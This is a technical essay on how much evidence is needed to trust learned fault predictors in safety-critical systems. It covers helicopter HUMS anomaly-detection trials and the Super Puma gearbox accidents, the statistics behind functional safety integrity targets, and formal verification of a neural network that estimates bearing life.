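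For 2008, GE Aviation converted every fitness score to a "probability of anomaly" between 0 and 1 and set one alarm threshold of 0.9 for all components. It calibrated this scale with artificial outliers drawn from each model, so the scale did not depend on the few real outliers in the records. A value of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a fault, because the calculation omits the base rate of faults and a broken sensor can score as high as a cracked gear.

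GE Aviation described 15 example cases from the first trial and 15 more from the second trial and the year between.

| GE Aviation's assessment | First 15 cases | Second 15 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new detector found the fault | 6 | 1 |
| Both systems found the fault | 4 | 9 |
| Only the old system found the fault | 1 | 0 |
| The old system's alert was false or premature | 1 | 0 |
| The new detector's alert was false or premature | 2 | 1 |
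| Cause unknown | 2 | 4 |

The first column adds up to 16 because one gearbox appears in two rows. "Fault" includes faults in the monitoring equipment, which account for five of the six faults that only the new detector found in the first set. The sixth was a possible fault in a main gearbox. Bristow rejected that gearbox in March 2006, shortly before the trial, because there was metal in the oil. Nobody identified the source of the metal, so its connection with the alerts is unproven.

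In the one case that the new detector missed, the old system had flagged a tail gearbox shaft for high once-per-revolution vibration, and inspectors found damage to three bearings in the tail rotor. The new detector's scores fell, but not far enough to trigger an alert. GE Aviation suggested that the training data may have included the same problem as part of normal behaviour, since other aircraft had suffered similar bearing damage after a change of grease. It also suggested that the eight-indicator models may have been too insensitive to a trend in just one indicator. Combining indicators helps when several change slightly, but it can hide a fault that affects only one.

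GE Aviation then built extra models that used only the two shaft indicators, and these flagged the missed case. But the case was by then part of development, so it was no longer an independent test. Better evidence came later, when the new models also flagged two other tail rotors on which the old system had raised alerts. On one of them, mechanics replaced worn bearings and the alerts stopped.

### Alarms that nobody confirmed

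Few of the 30 cases had a confirmed mechanical cause. GE Aviation judged whether an alert was correct by whether the operator decided maintenance was necessary and whether the readings returned to normal afterwards. Neither proves there was a fault. Each gearbox has its own typical level of vibration, so replacing a healthy gearbox with an unusual level can also bring the readings back to normal.

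The direct way to check a prediction is to take the gearbox apart. Bristow asked the manufacturer for strip reports, which describe what mechanics find inside a rejected gearbox, but received none during either trial. Bristow was therefore in much the same position as a storage company that replaces every disk its predictor flags without testing any of them. The CAA concluded that the lack of this feedback seriously hinders the development of HUMS.

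Some alerts had a clear explanation. Mechanics found a worn bearing mount on one input shaft, and signs that a cooling fan had rubbed against its casing. When Bristow suspected a faulty data unit, it moved the unit to another aircraft and the alerts moved with it. But the meshing vibration of one bevel wheel was abnormally weak from the start of monitoring, then rose to a normal level over about a month, and nobody could explain either the low level or the rise.

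GE Aviation also calculated the effect of raising the alarm threshold from 0.9 to 0.98. This would have reduced the number of alerts in 2008 from 1,509 to 587 and still flagged 14 of the second 15 cases. That would save a lot of work, but these cases cannot show how many real faults the higher threshold would miss, because most were unconfirmed and GE Aviation had selected them as examples.

The trials gave good evidence about workload, the reliability of the nightly data transfer and the detection of faulty sensors. Detecting faulty sensors is valuable because they can hide real faults. Neither trial produced a confirmed gear crack, so the detection rate for the most dangerous faults remained almost unknown.

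A later CAA paper, *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012), applied the method to tail rotors and included data from three accidents or incidents. Even if the method detected all of three independent failures, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 63%.

### Two planet gears that broke in flight

On 1 April 2009, the main rotor came off a Super Puma helicopter (G-REDL) over the North Sea, killing all 16 people on board. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) traced the accident to a fatigue crack in a planet gear. Eight of these gears turn inside a fixed ring in the second stage of the gearbox's epicyclic module, just below the rotor. The inside of each planet gear is also the outer surface of a bearing, and the crack probably started on that surface.

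G-REDL had a conventional HUMS with a separate threshold for each monitored indicator. The system computed 98 indicators for the gears and bearings in the epicyclic module, but only 18 had thresholds, and none of these were for bearings. One sensor covered both stages of the module. The software also used the wrong speed ratios for some bearing indicators, which made them invalid.

After the accident, investigators asked GE Aviation to apply the method from the CAA's trial to G-REDL's data. The analysis found no anomaly related to the failed gear, and the data for that gear's stage of the gearbox were well within the fleet's normal range. Some of the input data were invalid, so this was not a fair test of what vibration monitoring could achieve with a better HUMS. But even with correct speed ratios, the method might not have detected the fault. A review of other planet gears on the same helicopter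 type that had suffered spalling, or flaking of the bearing surface, found no change in vibration in any case. Mechanics had discovered all of these cases through metal in the oil.

Bearing faults are hard to detect because bearing vibration is weak and fades quickly with distance, and the path from a planet gear to the sensor changes as the gear travels round the ring. The vibration is also out of step with the shaft, so the health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) cannot remove noise by averaging over revolutions. Jarvis and Sleight point out that the new method depends on the quality of the indicators. If a defect leaves the indicators within their normal range, no anomaly detector that uses them can flag it.

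The manufacturer relied mainly on a different warning sign, the metal particles it expected a deteriorating planet gear bearing to shed before it failed. This expectation proved unsafe on 29 April 2016, when a closely related helicopter, LN-OJF, lost its main rotor near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. According to the Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018), a fatigue crack had started at a microscopic pit in the bearing surface of a second-stage planet gear. The crack grew beneath the surface, released few particles, and then turned towards the gear teeth and broke the gear.

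The crew received no warning. The investigators concluded that the maintenance procedures and monitoring systems on LN-OJF were unlikely to detect a failure that developed this way, and found that nobody had previously anticipated or assessed this failure mode. The physical argument for relying on metal debris to reveal a fault did not apply to this crack.

Rejected gears provided examples of real failures that had not killed anyone, and examining them more closely might have exposed the problem earlier. Before the G-REDL accident, the manufacturer had judged that damage to a planet gear's bearing surface would not endanger the helicopter, so it did not routinely send gears rejected for spalling to its laboratory. After LN-OJF, the Accident Investigation Board Norway found that few second-stage planet gears had reached their intended service life, and that the manufacturer had not routinely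 examined rejected parts to understand the damage.

### From sensor to grounding

G-REDL's vibration data gave no usable warning, but its oil system gave one a week before the accident, when a magnetic detector in the epicyclic module caught a metal particle. The operator did not ground the helicopter in response.

| Date in 2009 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 March | The HUMS recorded 667 chip warnings. The data card, which was probably full, did not close properly, so the ground station displayed no alert. |
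| 25 March, morning | The system recorded more warnings. By the time staff saw an alert, the helicopter had left on its next flights. |
| 25 March, later | An engineer found a particle 2.88 mm long. Staff did not open the epicyclic module, as the manual required, and identified the particle as harmless plating. |
| 25 March, evening | The operator cancelled its plan to replace the gearbox. |
| 26 to 31 March | Extra inspections found no more particles. |
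| 1 April | The HUMS recorded four more chip warnings in the last minutes of the flight, but this detector had no display in the cockpit. |

Misunderstandings made the fault harder to identify. Engineers had recently replaced the rotor head, a job that had left harmless particles in other gearboxes. The manufacturer's specialist believed that the particles in this gearbox had come from a different part of it and gave advice on that basis. The operator had also contacted the specialist about a strange vibration trend in a bevel gear, which turned out to be caused by an error in the ground station. A ring of magnets inside the gearbox also made debris from the epicyclic module less likely to reach a detector.

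The first warning on 1 April came about three minutes before the loss of oil pressure. Two seconds after the pressure was lost, the helicopter stopped responding to the controls. Even a cockpit display would have given the pilots very little time, so the best chance to prevent the accident was on 25 March.

A similar breakdown occurred in 2016 on G-WNSR, a Sikorsky S-92 that lost control of its tail rotor while landing on a North Sea platform. Its HUMS had already recorded vibration above the limits, but maintenance staff did not identify this in time. The recording would have counted as a successful detection in a test of the sensor and software alone.

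What matters for safety is the detection rate of the whole chain. Suppose that a fault has to change the readings, the software has to display an alert, an engineer has to interpret it correctly, and the operator has to ground the aircraft. If each step works 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain succeeds in

0.95⁴ = 81%

of cases. A better model can improve only part of this. Operators can test the later steps without waiting for a failure, for example by inserting an old alert into the ground station without notice and checking whether staff take the right action. They should include awkward cases such as a full data card, because a fault in data transfer can make a dangerous machine look healthy.

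### How regulators responded

The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued three emergency directives within a month of the G-REDL accident. The first required operators to inspect the epicyclic chip detector every 10 flying hours or after the last flight of the day. The second added a single inspection inside the module. The third replaced both, kept their main requirements and ordered operators to remove the ring of magnets. In July 2009, the manufacturer published a new guide to identifying particles, with colour pictures. It warned that a growing fatigue crack releases few particles and develops faster than ordinary surface wear.

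The data card fault took longer to resolve. It recurred in July 2010 on another helicopter from the same operator. In 2011, the manufacturer released ground station software that monitors for it, and warned other operators.

The CAA recommended the new anomaly detector for helicopter fleets that support the UK's offshore industry, and wrote in December 2011 that this detector or an equivalent would bring gearbox monitoring to a satisfactory level. That was too optimistic for planet gear bearings, because Jarvis and Sleight had reported a month earlier that the method detected nothing in G-REDL's data. By December 2011, one manufacturer had licensed GE Aviation's detector, and Eurocopter was developing its own version for types including the EC225, the model of LN-OJF. Eurocopter planned trials for 2012, but that does not establish that LN-OJF carried such a system four years later.

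After the LN-OJF accident, EASA grounded the EC225 LP and the AS332 L2 in June 2016 and lifted its ban that October. The UK and Norwegian authorities kept theirs until July 2017. The Accident Investigation Board Norway concluded that the actions taken after G-REDL had not been sufficient to prevent a second loss. EASA had proposed stricter rules on fatigue in 2010, but in 2018 the Norwegian investigators found weaknesses in its certification requirements for large helicopters and issued 12 safety recommendations.

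## How much evidence functional safety targets demand

Helicopter regulators tightened their rules after the crashes, whereas engineers in oil, gas and chemical plants usually set a numerical limit on how often a protective system may fail before they install it. Many of these limits come from IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. To show by testing alone that a learned failure predictor meets even the standard's modest targets, a company would need more real faults than most fleets will ever record.

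### From a hazard to a number

A hypothetical company has 40 compressors that pump flammable gas. About twice a year, a bearing in one of them begins to fail in a way that could let the rotor strike the casing and release the gas. The company wants a learned predictor to stop the compressor before the rotor can strike the casing.

The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) repeats the main definitions from IEC 61508. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case the pressurised gas. A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. Here, it stops the compressor before the casing breaks. Each developing bearing fault is a demand on that function, and the function fails dangerously if the compressor keeps running.

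Random hardware failures happen when parts wear out or break, as when a sensor cable corrodes or a shutdown valve sticks. Systematic failures come from the design, manufacturing or procedures, and they recur until someone removes the cause. A software bug can cause them, and so can a gap in the training data. A predictor trained without examples of a certain kind of bearing damage may miss it every time.

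The probability of software failure describes uncertainty about which inputs cause failure and when they will arise. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) makes this point in response to some software experts who used to argue that probability does not apply to software, because a program that fails on an input will always fail on that input.

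IEC 61508 groups the permitted probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for functions that a machine needs no more than once a year. Each compressor develops a dangerous fault about once in 20 years, so this column applies to the predictor. The last column would apply to a learned controller that constantly adjusts a valve to keep the gas flow stable.

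If the company accepts one rupture per compressor every 20,000 years, the safety function may fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, which is the upper limit of SIL 3.

### Three hundred faults take 150 years

By the rule of three, the company needs to test the predictor on about 300 faults, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. For continuous use with a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in t hours is exp(−λt), so the company needs about 3/λ hours without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below λ.

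| Claim at 95% confidence | Test with no failures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 miss in 10 demands | 30 demands | 15 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 demands | 150 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 demands | 1,500 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 demands | 15,000 years |
| Less than one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years on one machine |

The first four times assume two faults a year across the fleet and a predictor that never misses. If it misses one fault, the test for 1 in 100 grows from about 300 demands to 473, or from 150 years to about 236.

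Failure-free hours can make the evidence look much better than it is. Together, the 40 compressors run for about 350,000 hours a year, and the last column of the SIL table requires 300,000 hours for SIL 1. Someone who used that column by mistake would conclude that one failure-free year is enough for SIL 1, even though the predictor would have faced only two faults in that year.

The company could speed up the test by replaying old recordings, since a computer can process a recorded fault in seconds, but replaying ten faults 300 times still tests the predictor on only ten faults. It could also damage bearings on a rig, but this is expensive and, as in the helicopter programmes, the artificial damage may not resemble natural damage.

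### Why testing cannot support the extreme claims

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that some targets are too strict for any feasible test to show they have been met. Both concern ordinary software and targets such as the one for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A target this strict makes more sense when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

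Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

A developer could instead find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The program would meet the target after 23 fixes if the fitted trend continued, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, and nobody could check that the trend holds that far.

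Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing improves reliability more slowly over time because testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also worked out what a failure-free run says about the future. For someone with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

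t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without prior knowledge, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000. To be 50% sure of a billion more failure-free hours, the tester needs to have seen a billion already. Prior knowledge can improve these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini show that if the test is short compared with the target, nearly all the final confidence has to come from that prior knowledge.

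*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisits this argument and rejects the common reading that it set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, on what can be demonstrated. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. For example, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the test can recognise a wrong answer. The compressor predictor has this problem at a far less demanding target, because the company has no reliable way to simulate the full range of real bearing faults.

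### What prior evidence can add

Companies usually start with some relevant knowledge. The developer may have tested the predictor on other compressors, and engineers may understand how the bearings fail. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. But it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible miss rate, and few experts can honestly supply one.

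Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version by Bishop and colleagues, an expert makes one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the predictor misses at most 1 fault in 2,000." The method then finds the worst prior distribution that agrees with the statement. Let y be the claimed miss rate (0.0005) and x the remaining doubt (0.01). Before any testing, the worst case is that the miss rate is exactly y if the expert is right, and 100% if the expert is wrong. The chance of missing the next fault is then

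(1 − x)y + x = 0.0105

or about 1 in 95. The 1% of doubt accounts for almost all of it.

Successful tests help quickly, because a predictor that misses everything could not have passed them. After n detected faults, the worst case puts the doubt at some intermediate miss rate z, and the chance of missing the next fault is

[(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿy + x(1 − z)ⁿz] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ]

where z is the value above y that makes the result as large as possible. After 50 successes, z is about 2%, which is high enough to be dangerous but low enough for the predictor to have passed the test by luck. The first row of the table uses the expert's 99% confidence, and the other rows repeat the calculation for less confident experts.

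| Prior confidence in at most 1 miss in 2,000 | Before testing | After 10 detected faults (5 years) | After 50 detected faults (25 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.05% | 0.085% | 0.057% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.42% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.7% | 0.60% |

With 99% prior confidence, the predictor gets below the company's limit of 0.1% after ten faults, but with 90% it is still above the limit after 50. Ten successes alone would leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the miss rate, so the result depends almost entirely on the expert's opinion. For a learned predictor, 99% confidence in such a low miss rate is hard to justify. A near-perfect score on a public bearing dataset would not justify it if the same bearings were in the training and test data.

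In this version, no number of successes can bring the result below the expert's original 1 in 2,000. Bishop and colleagues remove that floor by letting the expert give some probability that the system has no faults at all. They suggest this might be reasonable for a very simple system whose designers have formally verified parts of it. An expert could plausibly do this for a relay that trips at a fixed limit, but not for a neural network trained on a few dozen failures.

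The conservative answer also depends on how many future demands it covers, because a prior that is the worst case for the next demand may not be the worst case for a series. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst case for a series. Suppose the company wants 99% confidence that the predictor will catch the next 46 faults, which would arrive over 23 years. If every miss rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the company needs 4,602 successes first. When Salako and Muhammad kept only three ranges of that prior and assumed the worst within each, the requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 successes, depending on where they drew the boundaries.

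### When old successes stop counting

All these calculations assume that demands are independent and that the miss rate stays the same. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the independence assumption and finds that, if the assessor allows that successes may tend to come in runs, conservative confidence in the system rises at first and then falls towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate. One explanation is that a very long run of successes could come from a reliable system, but also from a poor one if the tests were nearly identical.

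A change in conditions also reduces the value of old successes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which autonomous vehicles move to a new operating area, and 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area could replace only about 120 in the new one. This case was favourable because adverse scenarios were rarer in the new area (9% instead of 14%). If the company moved its predictor to compressors with a different bearing design, it would have less reason to think the new conditions were no worse.

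Another possibility is to start with a small deployment and expand it as safe operation accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach, known as confidence bootstrapping. It limits the harm from a bad predictor, but it would be very slow for the compressors. If the company started with four of its 40 machines, it would see one dangerous fault every five years.

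### Controlling how engineers build the system

Because tests cannot provide enough evidence for the higher levels, standards also control the development process. IEC 61508 recommends stricter design, review and verification practices as the SIL rises. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, though it states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way will be very difficult.

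Good practice makes mistakes less likely, but nobody knows by how much. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini call it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the practices for a given safety integrity level proves about the finished system. Bishop and colleagues add that the standard does not specify how confident an assessor should be that a system is within its band.

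A developer's past successes do not prove that its next system will meet its target either. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next system succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far short of a 99.9% guarantee. Even that figure assumes somebody has established that the first ten systems met their targets.

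Some engineers conclude that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults. Littlewood and Strigini respond that these engineers still have to argue that their preferred practices lead to fewer accidents, and that this is a claim about frequencies. I think Littlewood and Strigini are right, but the probabilities are useful only if assessors are willing to report when the evidence falls short.

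Process controls also fit learned systems less well than ordinary software. ISO/IEC points out that a learned function's behavior depends more on observed data than on a written specification. Reviewers can check every line of the predictor's code without discovering that its training data lack an important kind of bearing damage.

### An independent trip

The other response is to rely less on the learned predictor. The company could add a conventional trip, a simple device that stops the compressor when the rotor moves more than a fixed distance from its normal position. Engineers can test the trip by feeding it a false position signal, and they have failure records for its valves and relays. If they can show that the trip alone fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous faults, the company meets its target without the predictor. The predictor can still be useful for giving earlier warnings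 and avoiding expensive damage.

The trip needs its own sensor, power supply and shutdown valve, and the predictor must not be able to block it. The trip also needs regular tests, because if the predictor stops most compressors early, the trip will rarely act and a stuck valve could go unnoticed for years.

The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK used a similar arrangement. As Bishop and colleagues describe, it has a software-based primary protection system and a simpler hardware system as backup. The original requirement was that the software fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the engineers could make a stronger claim for the backup. The regulators accepted this figure, and extensive statistical tests later supported it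 with high confidence.

The compressor company can copy the design but probably not the tests. Sizewell B's testers could run the software on many representative demands, but the company cannot produce many representative bearing faults.

### Why two failure probabilities do not simply multiply

Now suppose that the trip is less reliable and fails on 1 in 100 faults. If the company adds a predictor that misses 1 in 10, it can multiply the two figures to get a combined failure rate of 1 in 1,000 only if the two fail independently. Under that assumption, the company could demonstrate its share of the target with 30 detected faults, which would take 15 years instead of 1,500.

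The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(trip fails) × P(predictor misses, given that the trip fails)

The last term may be much higher than 1 in 10, because a fault that is hard for one system to detect is often hard for the other. In this example, a tenth of the faults are hard to detect.

| Type of fault | Share of faults | Predictor misses | Trip fails | Both fail |
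|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.33% |

Within each type, the two systems fail independently, but overall they fail together on 1 in 300 faults rather than 1 in 1,000, so the company misses its target. Without an assumption about how the failures are related, the two overall rates only limit the combined rate to between 0 and 1%. Shared parts can push it towards the top of that range. If both systems close the same valve, for instance, neither can compensate when it sticks.

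The crack that brought down the helicopter LN-OJF was a hard fault in this sense, because neither the oil system nor vibration monitoring was likely to detect it.

Experiments with software found the same pattern. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which Knight and Leveson had different people separately write 27 versions of a program, then ran the versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

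A long test without a joint failure is weak evidence of independence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. A tester could run the versions for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and overestimate the system's safety about a thousandfold by assuming independence.

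To measure the last term in the formula directly, the company would need faults on which the trip had failed. Showing that the predictor misses fewer than 1 in 10 of these takes about 30 of them. Since the trip fails on 1 fault in 100, the company would have to wait for 3,000 faults, or 1,500 years, which is as long as it would take to test the predictor alone against the original target. Making the two systems physically different is still worthwhile because it gives engineers a reason to expect fewer joint failures, but they would have to rely on judgement to estimate the size of the benefit.

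### New documents for learned safety functions

When ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. TR 5469 offers guidance rather than requirements, and sorts uses of AI in two ways.

Usage levels describe how directly the AI can affect safety. At level A, the AI is part of the running safety system. At level B, engineers use AI only to develop that system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, separation from the safety function prevents the AI from affecting it. A predictor that stops the compressor by itself is level A. One that only advises mechanics, while an independent trip protects the machine, could be level C or D, depending on how completely the company separates the predictor from the trip.

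Technology classes describe whether engineers know how to show that the AI is safe. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II also requires other methods to fill gaps in the standards, and engineers can identify those methods. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III. A simple formula with a well-understood physical basis might qualify for Class I, but a neural network trained on vibration data probably would not.

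The report also warns that as a model learns from a growing number of common cases, it can come to fit rare but real ones less well. A model that keeps learning in service also gradually becomes different from the one engineers tested. After every retraining, the compressor company would have to ask how many of its few detected faults still count as evidence about the current model.

For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It extends two existing standards: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, where a system works as designed but that is not good enough. Missing an unfamiliar fault is a functional insufficiency, as the predictor may have no broken part or bug. ISO says that AI applications vary too much, and change too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements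 that would guarantee an acceptable risk. Developers instead have to build an assurance argument, a structured case for why their particular system is safe, and keep re-evaluating it after the vehicles are on the road.

A successor to TR 5469, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. Part 1 contains requirements for AI in safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect against AI failures. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, says that developers should use Part 1 alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance. According to *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, experts from the international committees on AI and functional safety are writing the series together.

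ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains worked examples. According to its project record, the vote on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. It was still a draft for comment at that stage, so a compressor company could not cite it as a published specification.

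## Certifying a learned life estimator for aircraft bearings

Aviation regulators also have to decide what evidence to accept for a learned system before many failures have happened. In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace, a supplier of aircraft equipment, published a study called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance). Formal methods prove a statement about a program for every input in a given range, instead of testing inputs one at a time. The study applied them to a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimates are for maintenance on the ground. EASA did not certify the network, and the study demonstrates evidence that a developer might one day submit without recommending a particular method or tool.

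### The network and the missing evidence

Collins also released the estimator as a public test problem for verification tools, described in *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024). It comes in three versions, all convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters along the data to pick out patterns. Each version has between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It takes in a window of 400 to 800 sensor measurements from several successive moments and outputs a single estimate of remaining life.

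The usual evidence for certifying aviation software doesn't help much with a learned life estimator. Engineers normally measure how much of a program their tests exercise and trace each part of the code to a requirement. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that full coverage is too easy to reach with a neural network, because a few inputs can exercise all of it. Engineers also can't trace a single weight to a requirement. A network could pass both checks and still raise its estimate of a bearing's remaining life from 80 hours to 300 because of slight sensor noise.

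Before relying on the estimator, a developer has to show that it is stable near recorded data, that it is accurate throughout its operating domain, and that this domain includes the failures that matter. The operating domain, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the developer claims the model works. For a bearing, these might be ranges of speed, load and temperature. Formal methods can establish stability and, in simple cases, some of the accuracy claim.

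### Proving one property

Let x be a recorded input and f(x) the network's estimate. A stability property requires that, for every input z whose values are all within a share ε of the recorded ones,

|f(z) − f(x)| ≤ d

where d is the largest change the engineer will accept. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, illustrates this with an ε of 5% and treats it as a search for the worst case. The property holds if no permitted input takes the output past its limits. Random testing can find a violation but cannot rule one out, because there are infinitely many inputs in the range.

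A toy network with one hidden layer shows how a proof works. It has two inputs, vibration v and load L, scaled so that both recorded values are 1:

h₁ = max(0, v + L − 1)

h₂ = max(0, v − L)

estimated life = 100 − 20h₁ − 30h₂ hours

For the recorded input, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the estimate is 80 hours. Suppose each input can vary by up to 10%, and the estimate must stay within 8 hours of that value, between 72 and 88. The simplest method passes the lowest and highest possible values through the layer.

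| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| v and L | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| h₁ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Estimated life | 100 − 24 − 6 = 70 | 100 − 16 − 0 = 84 |

The lower limit of 70 is outside the permitted range, so this calculation doesn't prove the property. But the limit is too pessimistic because it combines the highest h₁, which requires a load of 1.1, with the highest h₂, which requires a load of 0.9, and the load can't have both values at once.

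The solver can get a better bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If v is at most L, then h₂ is 0 and the estimate is 120 − 20v − 20L, which is never below 76. If v is larger than L, the estimate is 120 − 50v + 10L, which is never below 74. Both bounds are above 72, so the property holds for every input in the range.

If the engineer accepts a change of only 5 hours, the property fails and the solver returns a counterexample, v = 1.1 and L = 0.9, for which the estimate is 74 hours. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input.

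The solver may also run out of time. Each hidden unit that could be either zero or positive within the range can double the number of cases, so 20 such units can produce over a million. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists the bearing networks as having 5,500 to 28,000 units. The best tools avoid most of these cases by computing tighter limits than those in the table and splitting a case only when the limits are inconclusive.

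### What the solvers settled

Collins wrote three kinds of property for the estimator. Robustness properties, stability properties like the one above, let 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties shift inputs in one direction by 5% to 20%. "If-then" properties require the estimate to be in an expected range whenever the inputs are in certain ranges.

In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 checks on the bearing networks, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. The results from two other tools show why proof and testing are both useful. CORA proved the same 45 but found no counterexamples, while SobolBox, which relies on sampling inputs, found all 17 counterexamples but proved only one property.

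The table compares these results with the best tool's results on other networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Bearing life | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
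| VGGNet16 images | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network had no unsettled checks, so the number of parameters is not the only limit. The type of network also matters, as do the number of inputs that may vary and how much they may vary. Computing time is a problem even for networks trained to be provably robust. On six such image classifiers, the competition's winning tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each. EASA concluded from ForMuLA that formal methods need further development before they can handle larger models.

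A proof also depends on the correctness of the software that produced it. One early-stage tool, Agate, received 17 penalties on the bearing networks for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the overall winner received one elsewhere in the competition. A developer should therefore confirm important results with a second tool. Ladner and colleagues want solvers to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

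### A stable estimate can still be wrong

The 17 refuted properties don't necessarily indicate defects. If 16 measurements rise by 40%, the bearing may be wearing out, and the estimate ought to change. An engineer has to decide whether each counterexample could occur and what the correct estimate would be.

An estimator can be proven stable and still be inaccurate. A network that always predicts 80 hours, for example, passes every stability check and any monotonicity check that allows the estimate to stay the same.

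Strict stability limits can conflict with early warning. A network that is barely allowed to react to small input changes cannot warn of a crack like the one in the Super Puma gearbox in 2002, when no single indicator was extreme. The range of input changes that the limits cover should therefore be based on the sensors' measured error, not on a round percentage.

The robustness checks on the bearing networks are also narrow, because they vary at most 16 inputs at once, out of 400 or more. A loose sensor or a change of lubricant could shift every value from one sensor across the whole window.

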